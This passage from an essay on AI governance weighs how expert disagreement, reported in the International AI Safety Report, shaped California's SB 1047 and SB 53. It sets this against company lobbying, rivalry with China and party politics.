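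Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The Paris Call has no trade rules like the ozone treaty's, so Google and Meta lose little by staying out.

Governments have had more success in getting researchers to set out what they disagree about. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which had nearly 100 expert contributors from 30 countries. It divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on society as a whole, such as lost jobs. According to the report, experts broadly agreed that the systems of that time could not cause a loss of control, but they differed greatly about the following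 years. Some considered it implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

The report Bengio chairs prints the range of expert opinion. This helps an official more than a letter from either side, because it separates the settled points from the open ones. It also makes it harder to present one researcher's opinion as the view of the field. Sceptics might object that Bengio is a party to the dispute, and a chair does influence emphasis, but printing the range of opinion partly answers that objection.

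The contributors also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Early measures might prove unnecessary or useless, while waiting for proof might leave society unprepared if AI improves suddenly. California's legislators quoted this passage in their analysis of SB 53. They could use an account of expert disagreement to support a modest precaution, whereas politicians who opposed the Kyoto Protocol had used disagreement to support delay.

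### Companies, China and party politics

A sceptic could conclude from these four episodes that researchers hardly matter, and that company heads, rivalry with China and party politics decide what happens. The evidence for company influence is good. Business groups had the audits removed from SB 53 after the governor's own experts had recommended outside assessment, and Meta's refusal alone meant that any coordinated slowdown would be incomplete.

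Rivalry with China makes a slowdown harder, as Amodei concedes. The rivalry explains less about SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish documents and would barely slow them down.

Party politics does little to explain what happened to AI bills in California. Newsom and Wiener are both Democrats, and the state senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 and SB 53 by 37 to 0. Party may matter more in Washington from January, when a Democratic Congress has to deal with a Republican president.

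Neither Newsom's veto message nor the committee papers on the two bills give disagreement among researchers as a reason to refuse a rule. This is evidence against a large direct effect, though officials do not always record whom they listened to. LeCun ran AI research at Meta for years while the company was forming its views on regulation, and he may have shaped them in conversations that left no public record. Meta may also have valued his opinions because they suited its business. Li's influence is easier to trace. The group she helped lead changed the text of the law, though the documents do not show that her own criticism did.
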